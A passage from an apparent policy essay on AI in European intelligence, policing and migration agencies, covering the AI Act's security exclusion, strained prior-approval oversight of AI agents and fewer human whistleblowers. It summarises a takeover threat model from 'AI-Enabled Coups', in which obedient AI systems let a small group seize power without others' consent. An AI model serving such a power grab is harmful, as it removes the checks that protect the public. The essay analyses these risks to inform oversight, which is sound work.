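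Expansion is not inevitable. iBorderCtrl ended without any country adopting it, and the British government withdrew its visa-streaming tool. Statewatch reports that eu-LISA apparently dropped a plan for a "centre of excellence" for AI in policing and migration. Consultants had also suggested using AI to monitor how well migrants integrate and to assign asylum seekers to detention centres, but as of early 2025 Statewatch knew of no authority that did either. Courts have also ruled against SyRI and against self-learning criteria for passenger checks.

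These replies show that individual projects often fail, but they don't refute the argument about data and powers. A government can easily abandon a lie detector that doesn't work, but it has much less reason to close a working fingerprint database. Courts also tend to act late. Passenger checks had been running for years before the Court of Justice limited them.

### What changes with more capable AI

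An agency that wanted to use a lie detector for something else would have to retrain it or buy new software, which leaves a trace. With a general assistant, an analyst can ask about a foreign spy and then, just by typing another question, about the organiser of a protest. The AI Act's exclusion depends on purpose, so whether it covers the second question depends on how the agency describes its purpose. If the Dutch services could not restrict stored datasets to their permitted purposes, they will find it harder to restrict a tool that answers any question.

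Prior approval also becomes less useful when software acts by itself. The TIB's three members review almost 100 requests a week, and a permission usually lasts three months. That works when people carry out each operation and need time to do it. An AI agent could take thousands of steps under a single permission, such as reading one person's messages and then deciding whom to look at next. A committee couldn't check every step, so it would have to judge the system before use and inspect samples of its actions afterwards. Dutch law isn't ready for this, because the current intelligence law has no stricter safeguards for more powerful methods of analysis, as the Rathenau Instituut points out.

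Even a lawful method can have unintended effects. The CTIVD's *Filteren uit een ongerichte stroom gegevens* describes how the services filter intercepted data. To find unknown threats, they need a broad filter, which makes them store more data. The CTIVD concluded that the law permits this but questioned whether lawmakers had foreseen it. More capable AI will probably produce many such cases by making it practical to analyse data that people would never have had time to read.

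Human staff are a form of oversight because they can refuse an order or report it. The CTIVD accepts reports of suspected wrongdoing from current and former employees of the services, and its annual report for 2025 covers a first series of them. An agency that replaces analysts with AI has fewer people who might report wrongdoing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, makes a broader version of this point. Leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do that work and obeyed only the people at the top, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent. This forecast depends on systems far more autonomous than those that score visa applications. A model can also refuse tasks, as Claude sometimes did with government users, but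 a government can ask for a version that refuses less. Such a version would do most harm in military and security agencies, and because of the exclusion, the AI Act would not require anyone to test how they use it.

Only a few companies can build the most capable models, which adds to the risk. An agency that has built its work around one company's model can't easily drop it when a fault appears, and inspectors may need the same company to explain how the model behaves. Statewatch already considers EU institutions structurally dependent on the contractors that build and maintain their border and police databases.

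However, the AI Act places duties on the developers of capable models, a control that iBorderCtrl's lie detector never had. These duties help most when an agency uses nearly the same model as the public.

More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes. If a model summarises asylum interviews more reliably than a tired official, the lack of a duty to test it does less damage. The remaining danger is deliberate misuse, and most of the Act's high-risk duties offer little protection against it. For example, a program that correctly identified every critic of a government would pass an accuracy test. Independent approval and limits on surveillance would be more useful, and for intelligence services these come mainly from national law.

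Public attention may help too. The Dutch visa scores went unnoticed for years, whereas two clauses in Anthropic's contract became international news. But the clauses drew attention because a company and a government quarrelled in public, and most uses of AI inside an agency will not cause such a quarrel. Attention also does not necessarily bring inspectors more money. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4% as it was taking on the oversight of AI, and it has warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough.
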